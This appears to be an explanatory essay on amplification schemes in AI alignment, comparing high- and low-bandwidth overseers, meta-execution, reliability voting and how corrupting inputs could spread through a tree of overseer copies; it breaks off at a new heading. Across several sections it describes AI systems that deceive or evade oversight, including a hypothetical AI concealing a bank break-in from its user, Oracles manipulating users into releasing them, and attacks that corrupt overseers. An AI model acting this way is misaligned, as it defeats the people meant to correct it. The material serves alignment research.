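# High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers in amplification schemes: scaling, security and the trade-off between them

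## Amplification, its overseer and the question of bandwidth

Amplification is a family of proposals for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can perform or judge. A human overseer splits a hard task into parts, gives them to many copies of a weaker AI system and combines their answers. A new system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the overseer repeats the process with copies of the new system. Paul Christiano devised the scheme so that an AI could exceed human ability while still following human judgment. He and two colleagues published the first experiments while he worked at OpenAI.

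Bandwidth here is the amount of information that one copy of the overseer may read in one piece of work. A high-bandwidth overseer can use ordinary human skill, but may also read something harmful. A low-bandwidth overseer, who reads only a few words at a time, is easier to check and protect but may be unable to do the work.

A machine learning system improves only when it receives some signal of how well it is doing. For the game of Go, a program can compute who won, and for photographs, a person can supply the right label. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed to tasks for which neither signal exists, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can judge a transit plan at a glance, and evidence of how well it serves the city takes about ten years to arrive. A system that maximises a quick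 substitute, such as user satisfaction, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The three researchers proposed amplification as a way to build the missing signal from answers to easier questions.

### One round of amplification

The scheme takes its usual name from Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). It involves an overseer H and a model M. In the amplification step, H works on a task with many copies of M as assistants, and the whole group is called Amp(M). In the distillation step, a new model learns to reproduce the group's work alone and more quickly.

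Suppose a small manufacturer receives a 150-page supply contract and asks whether to sign it. H is a sensible adviser with only an hour, which is too little to study every page. H asks one copy of M to find each clause under which the manufacturer could owe an unlimited amount. A second copy works out what the supplier must pay for late delivery, and a third checks whether the definitions at the front alter the penalties at the back. The third copy reports that "delivery" means arrival at the port. H sees that this makes the penalty nearly worthless to the manufacturer, whose factory is far inland, and asks M who bears the cost of delays on the road. After a few such exchanges, H advises the manufacturer not to sign until the supplier changes two clauses.

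The question, the contract and the advice now become one training example. After many examples of this kind, distillation yields a model M₁ that reads a contract and gives, in seconds, advice of roughly the quality the group reached in an hour. In the next round H works with copies of M₁. A single question from H can now be as large as the manufacturer's original one, so H might ask for advice on ten contracts and then consider which supplier the company should depend on. Distillation turns the new group's work into M₂. In symbols, each round computes

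M₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Distill(Amp(Mₙ)),

and H stays the same throughout.

The gain in any one round can be small. Christiano and colleagues observed that ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one already provide something worth learning from. The new model learns only the answers, so it need not break a contract into questions as H did. It may learn to handle the document as a whole, which is often far more efficient.

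Accounts differ on where the process starts. Cotra assumed for her illustration that imitating H would produce a first model of nearly human ability. A commenter below her post called this misleading and noted that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. In the published experiments, the first model answered at random. H gets no useful help from such a model and answers the easy questions alone. The model learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns the new answers too.

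Cotra compared the procedure with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by training its neural network to predict the results of a longer search that used the same network. The comparison is limited because contract advice has no equivalent of Go's rule for who wins. What counts as good advice depends entirely on how H chooses questions and weighs the replies. If H's judgment is poor, or goes wrong in some situation, there is no outside score to reveal the error.

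Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model received a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. A model that can handle twenty applications can help to produce the answer for forty, because forty applications are twenty followed by twenty more. To save effort, a second model learned to imitate how the overseer split questions and combined answers, and it generated most of the training data. The main model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an ordinary learner that saw the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per task, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct examples. The loop therefore works in at least some domains. But the overseer was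 a hand-written program, and the researchers said their results did not show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks.

### HCH and the reuse of one judgment

Christiano had described the ideal limit of this process in January 2016 and called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH consists of a human with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as the same human would if that human also had the machine. The adviser with the contract can then consult a copy of himself about the penalties, that copy can consult another about the definitions, and so on without end. No copy spends longer on one piece of work than the original would, so any ability beyond the adviser's own must come from how the copies divide the labour.

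HCH matters because it sets an upper limit on what the scheme can achieve. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, suggested judging the scheme by what an overseer could do if he could delegate to copies of himself. Distillation trains a model to imitate this group, and the model will usually perform somewhat worse. In the toy experiments, it was always less accurate than the group. So if a vast tree of advisers could not give sound advice on the contract, a model that learned from such trees has no evident way to do so either. What the tree can do depends on what each adviser may read, which the definition of HCH does not specify.

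The number of copies grows quickly. A commenter on Cotra's post worked through the case in which the initial model is useless and H always has two assistants. The first trained model then imitates one human, the second imitates a human with two such assistants, or three humans in total, and the third imitates seven. After n rounds the model imitates 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is more than a million by the twentieth round.

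Every copy in the tree is the same person, H. If H misreads one kind of clause once in a thousand consultations, a tree of a million consultations will contain about a thousand such misreadings, some in answers that other copies rely on. Other copies can catch scattered mistakes like these. *Universality and security amplification* (Christiano, 2018) gives the example of a person who feels an urge to destroy everything on one day in a million. In a large group, copies will rarely feel it at the same time, so the rest can contain any that do. A weakness shared by every copy is harder to deal with, because an argument that would persuade H to sabotage the work would persuade every copy that saw it.

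### What the approach claims

Christiano's claims for the scheme are narrow. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it fails through ignorance or bad luck. He used the same definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

Christiano wanted the overseer, the group and the trained model all to be corrigible. Other writers had often used the word for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch, but *Corrigibility* (2017) used it more broadly. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. This is more a matter of effort and honesty than of skill. Wei Dai, who questioned the scheme closely in online discussion, took corrigibility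 to require near-human understanding of the user. Christiano replied, in the comments under Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), that he meant systems that help to the best of their abilities.

One example from that exchange distinguishes incompetence from incorrigibility. A user asks an AI to make some money, and it breaks into a bank without anyone noticing, unaware that the user would object. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence that a decent system should easily avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it concealed the break-in because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

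Christiano's case for amplification depends heavily on corrigibility. A group of many copies may drift away from what H values, and nobody can specify those values exactly enough to rule this out. He argued that a corrigible group would notice and manage the drift, because even an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can tell that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. Small errors would then shrink over successive rounds. He described the argument as informal and granted that an agent which learns to be corrigible can fail on inputs unlike those in its training.

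He also required the result to be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as an unaligned system that uses the same learning methods. A safe system that lagged far behind would give companies and governments a strong reason to use the unsafe one. Cotra thought the requirement reasonable for running costs, because the finished product is a trained model like any other, but she left the cost of training open.

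Saunders put the two requirements together in a short statement of what the approach offers: an agent as capable as some known, unaligned learning algorithm, and no more capable than that. He was careful to say that this was his own reading of Christiano's posts. On that reading, Christiano does not claim that the agent

- can directly solve every problem a human can solve;
- will never take a catastrophic action;
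- will never act on a misunderstanding of its instructions or of the user's values;
- could safely design its successors or improve itself;
- will outperform an unaligned competitor.

The first disclaimer allows the trained system to lack some of its overseer's abilities. The debate about bandwidth is largely about how many such losses the scheme can tolerate.

Cotra thought three conditions were necessary for even the modest claim to hold, though probably not sufficient. First, distillation must produce a model that behaves as the group would have, without acquiring aims of its own. Second, amplification must not turn well-meaning copies into a group that works toward something else. Third, at least some humans must be able to raise their abilities without limit by delegating to assistants about as clever as themselves. The amount each copy reads affects the last two conditions. Reading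 more makes delegation easier, but it also gives each copy more chances to encounter something that turns it against its purpose.

### How the question of bandwidth arose

Christiano noted a version of this tension when he introduced HCH in 2016. He wrote that a more guarded human makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests, and he left open whether a prudent human could secure those interests without losing capability. Many readers of his later posts still pictured the overseer as an ordinary helpful person who reads whatever the task requires, within a working day at most.

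In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano instead proposed protecting the group by breaking every task into pieces so simple that none could corrupt the person reading it. He accepted that this person would become what he called an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries, and would lose skills that depend on seeing a whole. He gave the example of translation, which he credited to Dai. Someone who knows French well may still be unable to translate a sentence piece by piece, because they can use that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence.

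In April 2018 Dai extended the translation example to corrigibility. In his reply to Christiano, he argued that a person's sense of what being helpful means may be just as inaccessible to introspection as a translator's feel for French. An overseer who learns from large pieces of material risks being corrupted, but one who learns from small pieces may never acquire the judgment the scheme needs. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

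Saunders published his post later the same month. He had found Dai's comments especially useful, and had come to think that the discussion mixed up two different overseers, which he named high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth. He introduced the labels because people were weighing the evidence wrongly. A reader could imagine capable humans working through documents together, find the scheme plausible, and then count Christiano's optimism as further support. But as Saunders understood him, Christiano thought the version most likely to work was the one whose overseers see almost nothing, so the reader would be combining evidence for two different designs. After separating the two kinds of overseer, Saunders was more nervous about the approach, because the low-bandwidth version needs people to solve several hard problems before training can begin.

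A commenter under Dai's post described the choice as a range. Overseers with more information could be competent but end up working for bad outcomes, while overseers with very restricted inputs could be well-intentioned but incompetent. The commenter did not know whether some point in between was good enough on both counts. This raises the questions of how much each copy of the overseer can read before a single bad input can turn it, and through it the group, against the task, and how little it can read before the group loses the abilities that made a human worth consulting.

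## Two kinds of overseer, and how a small view can handle a large task

Saunders defined his two overseers by what each may read. The high-bandwidth overseer is a human who receives an input and has a set time, between 15 minutes and a day, to process it. This person may read as much of the input as time allows, as well as the results of any subtasks they delegate. Requests can be anything expressible in natural language, and the main requirement is that the person tries to be helpful. The adviser with an hour for a 150-page contract is an overseer of this kind.

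The low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This rule applies to the original request and to every answer that comes back from a subtask, but the overseer may pass information to other copies without looking at it. An adviser working under this rule could never read the contract's penalty clause, but could ask one copy to find the clause and another to check whether the clause sets an upper limit.

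Both kinds of overseer have a finite set of possible inputs, but the high-bandwidth overseer's set is larger. It is still finite because a person can read only so much in a day. Christiano noted in *Universality and security amplification* that even the questions a human could articulate in a lifetime form a finite set. Bandwidth is therefore a scale, and Saunders's labels refer to two regions on it. The natural unit is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a set of 2ⁿ inputs corresponds to n bits.

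### How much fits into a small input

Judging roughly by how long a search for attacks would take, Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ queries, unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure about the range between. Saunders treated these numbers as sizes of the input set, which puts the range between about 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6) and about 100 bits (log₂ 10³⁰ ≈ 99.7). Christiano's "impoverished overseer", with a set of a billion queries, is near the bottom of that range at about 30 bits.

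Saunders also translated the range into more familiar units. Most of his figures hold up, but one does not.

| Unit | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Recomputed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 possible shades of grey | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English | 11.82 | 10 to 38 | 2 to 8 |

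The small difference for letters disappears if the space counts as a twenty-seventh character. The error in the last row is larger. A range of 10 to 38 words implies 2.62 bits per word, a value Saunders did not explain. The same number appears in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon calculated from the frequencies of English words that a word carries 11.82 bits, then divided by the average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. Saunders appears to have used this figure as bits per word. His 10 to 38 words are really 10 to 38 letters, or about 2 to 8 words.

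Shannon's figure of 11.82 bits doesn't account for context, which makes real sentences more predictable than a random sequence of words. In one of his experiments, a subject who knew the preceding 100 letters of a book guessed the next one until they got it right. From the number of guesses, Shannon estimated that the next character carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. *The predictability of letters in written english* (2007) gives 1 to 1.5 bits as the typical estimate from such experiments. At one bit per character, including spaces, 100 bits would hold about 18 words.

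That rate applies only deep inside a text. A reader of a short message has no earlier text to predict from, and Shannon's estimates for the opening characters are much higher. Summed from the first character, these estimates imply that 27 bits hold between 10 and roughly 20 characters, or two to four words. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore reads a short phrase at the lower mark and at most a sentence at the upper one.

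These conversions are also approximate because Christiano's numbers refer to queries drawn at random from those a person might think of, and more likely queries count as simpler. A common question can therefore take fewer bits than its length suggests.

Someone who reads 200 words a minute gets through 3,000 words in 15 minutes, the shortest period Saunders allowed a high-bandwidth overseer. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter for long passages, those words carry about 13,500 bits, more than a hundred times the top of the low-bandwidth range. Neither label covers the amounts in between, such as the paragraph or page that a copy might read.

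### A human as a lookup table

If an overseer can receive only a finite number of inputs, someone could write down in advance how the overseer would respond to each. Shannon made the same substitution for a person guessing the letters of a text. He showed that a record of the guesses is enough to reconstruct the text if the person's identical twin can make the same guesses again. A list can replace the twin, because useful predictions depend on only a limited number of preceding letters. There are finitely many such sequences, so the experimenter could ask the person for a guess after each one and record the answers.

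Saunders applied the same reasoning to the low-bandwidth overseer. A human could respond to every input in the set, and the resulting lookup table could take the human's place. It would send the same questions to other copies and combine their answers in the same way. At one response every 30 seconds, a person working a 40-hour week would need about 400 years to cover 10⁸ inputs, so 400 people could fill the table in about a year. Nobody could fill a table with 10³⁰ entries, so at that end of the range the equivalence holds only in principle.

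The substitution requires every copy to start in the same state, with no memory of earlier work. The table also needs an entry for everything a copy could have read so far, including the replies to its own questions. Christiano's definition of a query covers the whole interaction, so a copy that reads 20 bits on each of five occasions has read 100 bits, and the table needs entries for all the combinations.

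Saunders drew a practical test from this. Anyone who doubts that a large group of lookup tables could perform some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth humans could. The test helps prevent the natural mistake of assuming that a sensible adviser at each point in the tree would notice if something about the contract looked wrong. If each adviser sees only three words, even a sensible one can contribute no more than a fixed response to those words. Any further ability has to come from the way the responses combine.

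The group could still be intelligent. A computer processor also makes fixed responses to small inputs, and very complex programs run on it. Christiano accepted the comparison and wrote that, if his impoverished overseer is universal, people could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by using a "giant lookup table of human responses" enough times. Whether a task is within reach therefore depends on whether anyone can find a set of simple responses that together accomplish it. A human's ability to do the task after seeing the whole of it is weak evidence that anyone can.

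There are still reasons to use a person. Instructions in ordinary language may be much easier to write than a complete table, and a person needs to answer only the questions that come up.

### Meta-execution

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for working with unread information. Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. A message might read "the smallest element of {green}", where {green} is a pointer to a list. The reader learns that the list exists but does not see its contents. Because messages can point to other messages, a tree of them can represent something of any size. For example, a contract can be a message with pointers to its chapters, each of which has pointers to its clauses.

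The first copy does not receive the user's request itself. It receives a question about what an agent in state {red} should do after receiving input {blue}. The colours are only names, so even the request remains unread until some copy decides to look at part of it. A copy can perform four operations:

1. Open a pointer and see the message behind it.
2. Create a new copy and receive a pointer to it.
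3. Send a message to a copy and see the reply.
4. Finish by composing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question.

A copy can include pointers it has never opened in the messages it sends. For example, it may ask another copy whether {blue} is a request for advice, and the other copy then decides how much of {blue} to open. The reply may be a single word, or it may contain more pointers, which the first copy can also pass on unopened.

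Nothing in the tree ever changes, including the copies. A copy that receives a request to sort the list {purple} returns a pointer to a new list, {black}, and leaves {purple} as it was. When copy A answers a question, the system keeps A, which has no memory of the exchange, and adds a new copy, A′, which remembers it.

Christiano's reason for this unusual rule is that, in a program that alters its own memory, each part relies on expectations about how other parts will use the shared data, and an overseer would have to know all these expectations from the start. If the data never changes, a copy only has to answer the question in front of it correctly. The rule also gives control over bandwidth, because a second question to A′ adds to what that copy has already read, while the same question to A starts from nothing.

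A budget keeps the process from running forever. The first copy might start with a billion operations. It uses one each time it views something or sends a message, and it must give part of its budget to any copy it expects a reply from. That copy can return whatever it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, but it can say that it needs more resources and explain why.

A low-bandwidth design needs a limit on the total that each copy reads, in addition to the budget and the pointers. The basic procedure does not limit the length of a message, and a copy with a large budget could open one pointer after another until it had read the entire contract. Saunders therefore regarded meta-execution as a general method most applicable to low-bandwidth overseers, though he thought a high-bandwidth overseer might need it too. For example, someone may have time to read one chapter of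 a mathematics textbook without acquiring the concepts that its hard problems require, and would then have to direct work on objects that they could not reason about themselves.

At the end, an ordinary computer program turns the group's reply into an action. It asks what string of characters the system should output, and then what state the agent should end up in. The state is already a message, so it needs no conversion. To get the string, the program asks for the first character, then for the string without that character, and repeats this until nothing remains. It works out each character's numerical code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is odd, then repeating both questions for half the number, rounded down, until it reaches zero. For a capital N, whose code is 78, it asks about 78, 39, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If a reply is anything other than yes or no, the program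 can ask again. This lets a group whose members each read only a few words write a document of any length.

The trained model does not have to work through such tiny steps. In the comments under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano explained that large trees of messages would represent the system's facts and models of the world. Distillation would compress these trees, and the trained model would work on the compressed versions. The overseer could unpack them to supervise the model.

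### How copies can find the meaning of a sentence

Dai found meta-execution hard to picture and asked Christiano to trace one task down from the top of the tree. The task was to find the meaning of a sentence about schoolchildren, which Dai had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano's answer shows how copies can work with meanings without reading them.

The first copy receives a pointer to the list of words and goes through every place where it could split the list in two. One split separates "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the words about their inability to sit still. For each split, the copy asks for the most plausible meanings of each part and then how those meanings could combine.

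The reply about the first part might describe a noun phrase that refers to {y} and implies {x}. The reply about the second might describe a verb phrase that implies {z} and attributes {w} to its subject. Another copy can combine the two into a statement that {y} has property {w}, with {x} and {z} as implications. This requires knowing how noun phrases and verb phrases fit together, but not that {y} is a group of children, just as a student can expand (x + y)² without knowing what x and y are.

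Several readings may survive, so further copies judge how plausible each one is. They can ask what would follow if the reading were correct, what other words the writer could have used, and how likely anyone would be to want to express this idea. Dai also had in mind a second reading, that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano conceded that the copies would have to go much deeper to reach it. He thought they might need to search for it in a large collection of texts, or among nearby meanings that a writer could have confused with the obvious one.

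The method is also slow in its simplest form. Dai's sentence has 20 words and therefore 19 possible cuts, each of which leads to two more questions about meaning. If the copies continue down to single words, they ask 3¹⁹ questions, more than a billion, and they still have to combine the answers. Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow. Much of this work is repetition, because the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so the system could store each answer and reuse it.

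### Finding a threat in a long letter

The same approach can handle a longer text. Suppose a company receives a letter of 64 sentences and wants to know whether it contains a threat. One sentence in the middle reads "Pay or your warehouse burns." The table below follows the copies that lead to this sentence and then examine it. The pointers have descriptive names to make the trace easier to follow, but the copies would see only arbitrary names such as colours.

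| Copy | Question it receives | Text it sees after opening the pointer | Replies it receives | Its own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does {letter} contain a threat? | Two parts, {first} and {second} | No; yes | Yes |
| 2 to 6 | The same question about a smaller part each time | Two parts, {first} and {second} | One no, one yes | Yes |
| 7 | Does {part} contain a threat? | One sentence, {words} | {meaning}, which it leaves unopened; yes; yes | Yes |
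| 8 | What does {words} mean? | Five words, each behind a pointer | {meaning}, which it leaves unopened | {meaning} |
| 9 | Does {meaning} predict harm to the reader? | Either {p} or {q} | No; yes | Yes |
| 10 | Does {p} predict harm to the reader? | An order to {act} | None | No |
| 11 | Does {q} predict harm to the reader? | {event} happens to {thing} | Yes; yes | Yes |
| 12 | Is {event} destructive? | Burning | None | Yes |
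| 13 | Does {thing} belong to the reader? | Your {object} | None | Yes |
| 14 | Does {meaning} contain an order? | Either {p} or {q} | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Does {p} contain an order? | An order to {act} | None | Yes |

Copies 1 to 6 halve the letter until copy 7 receives a single sentence. Other copies divide the rest of the letter in the same way, so the search needs 127 copies before any of them looks inside a sentence. Copy 8 starts the cutting procedure from Christiano's example, and the copies at the bottom of that procedure read one word each.

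No copy sees the whole threat. Copy 12 learns that something burns, but not whose property it is. Copy 13 learns that something belongs to the reader, but not that it is a warehouse. Copy 15 learns that there is an order, but not what the writer demands.

Suppose the copies use about 1,000 standard questions and descriptions, so that each takes 10 bits, and a single word takes 13. Copy 12 reads one question and one word, or 23 bits. Copy 1 reads a question, a description and two yes-or-no replies, or 22 bits. Every copy in the table stays below the lower mark of 27 bits. The copies below copy 8 that combine meanings would exceed it, since a question and two descriptions already take 30 bits, so they would have to split their work further.

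The trace works because copy 7 uses a simple rule that treats an order together with a prediction of harm as a threat. The same rule would wrongly label a safety notice that reads "Wear gloves or your hands burn" as a threat. To tell the two apart, copy 7 must also ask whether the writer would cause the harm. Neither sentence states this, although a person who read the whole letter would know at once. Dividing the letter into halves can also separate two sentences that are threatening only together, such as a remark about how dry the warehouse is and another about how easily fires start. Copies 1 to 6 would then also have to ask what the meanings of their two parts imply together. Pointers give the group access to the whole letter, but someone still has to work out which questions to ask.

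### What bandwidth does not measure

Saunders defines the high-bandwidth overseer as someone who reads whatever fits into the period available, so the time limit also limits the reading. In other cases, the amount of information and the time spent on it can vary independently. A low-bandwidth overseer could think about a two-word query for a week. Someone who glances for one second at an image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 16 shades of grey, has up to 400 bits in view, four times the upper mark. Saunders's main question about high-bandwidth oversight was whether people who do not understand a mathematics textbook could solve one of its problems in turns of 15 minutes each. Each of them would have little time but could still read several pages.

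An overseer's bandwidth is also separate from the number of times training calls on it. The thousands of calls in the toy experiments indicate how much human labour a similar experiment with people would require, but not how much a person would read in each call. A low-bandwidth scheme will usually call on its overseer more often, because each call accomplishes less.

The phrase "low bandwidth" was also used earlier in AI safety to describe a limit on what an AI may output. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied Oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They worried that a very intelligent Oracle might choose answers that manipulate its users into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must pick its answer from a list that its designers believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers,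 the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

This limit does not restrict what the AI may know. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of an Oracle that predicts which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. It could draw on everything ever written about these companies, but could reply only with one of their names. Its users may also read whatever they like from other sources. A low-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, may not read even an honest document if it exceeds the limit, though the overseer's group can produce output of any length. The two limits coincide only where a human reads an Oracle's answer, because capping the answer also caps what the human reads from the Oracle.

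The limits also address different dangers. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to protect people from an AI that they assumed would escape if it could. Christiano's limit protects well-meaning copies from harmful inputs from any source, even if nobody designed them.

Both designs have to account for small messages adding up. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. The designers might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half on its own, the two Oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that people can divide into parts and verify one part at a time. They also wanted each Oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it would have no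 reason to plan a harmful series of answers. With a low-bandwidth overseer, the risk depends on whether the same copy reads both messages. If it does, two 5-bit messages count as one 10-bit input, and a message that is safe for a fresh copy may not be safe for one that remembers the previous message.

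## How one corrupted copy can corrupt others

Saunders's main objection to high-bandwidth oversight was that it might not stay secure as the group grew. A copy that reads freely may come across an attack, which is any input, designed or not, that reliably makes the overseer stop cooperating. Saunders's examples included blackmail and a misleading philosophical argument. A copy that has met an attack is corrupted. It now works against the group's purpose and may try to expose other copies to the same input.

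The objection rests on four premises:

1. Some inputs would corrupt even a careful person.
2. A large enough group will meet one of them.
3. A corrupted copy can pass the corruption on through what other copies read.
4. No independent safeguard stops it.

All four have to hold before a single bad input can take over the group, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Inputs that would turn a careful person

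David Udell, a philosophy PhD student, looked for possible attacks on HCH in *HCH and Adversarial Questions* (2022). He first considered ideological books and speeches, which have led many people to abandon their earlier goals and work for a new cause. He did not think they posed a serious problem for HCH, because its designers can choose a level-headed person, put them in a research frame of mind and warn them about arguments that might change their values.

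Threats worried Udell more. Suppose a copy uses an automated theorem prover, and the program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of the reader unless the reader obeys an instruction. Checking the proof carefully would not protect the reader, who would find no mistake and might obey because they understood the argument. Udell knew of nobody who had met a convincing threat of this kind, but he could not rule one out.

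Udell's most general argument was based on the number of possible messages a copy could receive. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 280 characters. Nearly all are nonsense, and people have read only a tiny fraction of the rest. The human brain did not evolve to withstand every possible message, so Udell thought it likely that some short strings would change a reader's goals. This argument supports the existence of such strings but not any estimate of how hard they are to find, which matters more to a group that can read only a finite number of messages.

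A person could also stop cooperating without becoming malicious or irrational. A commenter under Udell's paper pointed out that someone who would never mislead others in ordinary life might do so if they had vastly greater resources and more was at stake. An adviser inside HCH might become convinced that an honest answer would lead to a disaster and there was no time to persuade the user. The user could then no longer rely on the answer, even though the adviser's values had not changed, so choosing a person of good character does not rule this out.

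Experiments on persuasion offer some evidence of how much text can influence a reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a written conversation changed people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. In their first experiment, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, just under the shortest period that Saunders allowed a high-bandwidth overseer. The AI persuaders shifted people's agreement 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours each on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

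The second experiment is relevant to bandwidth because it limited the length of the AI's replies. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. In the second, the AI led the debaters by 4.1 points even after they received eight hours of coaching. Its lead disappeared when the researchers restricted it to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before answering. This gives some support to limiting what an overseer reads. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion almost 10 points further than a neutral conversation did. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. And replies of 51 words are far longer than anything a low-bandwidth overseer would see.

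Persuasion also differs from corruption, since someone who changes their mind about a policy can remain an honest adviser. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so part of the change in opinion may have been a reasonable response to good arguments. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity. The text therefore affected what people did as well as what they said. Still, donating to charity is very different from secretly working against the people one has agreed to help. The experiments make it more plausible that some text could corrupt a careful reader, but they did not produce such a text.

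### Random failures, attacks and the size of the group

A large group is more likely than a small one to contain a failure of some kind. If a copy fails at random with probability p on each task, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent for 100,000 tasks, 63 percent for a million and 99.995 percent for ten million. A model that imitates 2²⁰ − 1 humans, as in the twentieth round of the earlier example, has a 65 percent chance of at least one failure if each human handles one task.

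Christiano's remedy for these failures is reliability amplification, which combines several copies to make rare random failures rarer. In his 2016 version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. With each copy failing independently with probability p, the group fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. When p is one in a million, the group fails about three times in a trillion decisions.

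This works only if sound copies can recognise each other's good proposals. Christiano gave the example of a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that have found different good answers cannot agree on any of them, they may be unable to exclude the bad one, which leaves a 1 percent chance of choosing it. Plans with several steps are harder, because three copies may have three different plans in mind. Once the group follows one copy's first step, the others must understand the plan well enough to continue if that copy fails later. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also mislead them about which proposal is better. The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the task.

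Voting also has to make up for the failures that delegation adds. Suppose a group splits a task into ten parts and a failure in any part ruins the answer. The failure rate rises from p to about 10p. If three such groups vote, it becomes about 3 × (10p)², or 300p². For p = 10⁻⁶, this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a large improvement. For p = 1 percent, it is about 3 percent, which is worse than a single copy. In this example, delegation with voting is more reliable than a single copy only if each copy fails less than about once in 300 tasks.

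An attack undermines the method differently from random failures, because all the copies that see it fail together. The table compares the two, using an attack that appears in one task in a million and corrupts every copy that sees it.

| Copies voting | Failure rate from random failures | Failure rate from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

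Many inputs would fall between these cases. A commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that voting makes errors more likely on questions that a copy usually gets wrong. If an input corrupts each reader 90 percent of the time, a vote among three fails 97 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the vote reduces the failure rate only to about 22 percent. The figure of 3p² therefore applies only where failures are rare on every input. A low average rate doesn't guarantee this, since an average of one in a million could come from a few inputs that almost always corrupt the reader.

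The failure formula also needs a different N for attacks, namely the number of different inputs the copies read. A million copies that read the same page have one chance of meeting an attack, because the page corrupts either all of them or none, while a million copies that each read a different page have a million chances. The risk also depends on r, the fraction of different inputs that are attacks. If r is one in a million, a group that reads a million different pages will probably meet an attack. If r is one in a trillion, the chance is about one in a million. Nobody has measured r, so we can't conclude that a group will meet an attack just because it is large.

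Udell argued that we should expect r to be small because people have been thinking and writing for a long time without producing many texts that corrupt careful readers. Ordinary human reasoning therefore seems to be an inefficient way to find such texts. Automated search through arbitrary strings or computations has no similar track record, so he suggested a rulebook that would forbid the copies from running such searches and require them to decline questions on dangerous subjects. The group would lose some ability but stay close to the kinds of thought that humans have already explored.

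The best reply to Udell was that other people need not follow the rulebook. A commenter described a rival using its own powerful AI to search for a message that looks harmless from outside but leads some copy inside HCH to ask a corrupting question. The copies would then be exposed to the result of an automated search, even though they had not run it themselves. Udell answered that he had assumed no such rival had access to HCH, and that he wanted the group to withstand only what it might encounter in its own research.

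That assumption excludes much of the work an overseer might want to do. The manufacturer's adviser has to read a contract that the supplier wrote, and a company cannot choose who writes to it. If somebody can search for an attack and deliver it, the fraction of ordinary texts that are attacks no longer matters, because one delivery is enough. It is therefore uncertain whether a large research group that chooses its own reading will meet an attack, but much more likely that a large group reading documents from competent opponents will.

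### Routes through the tree

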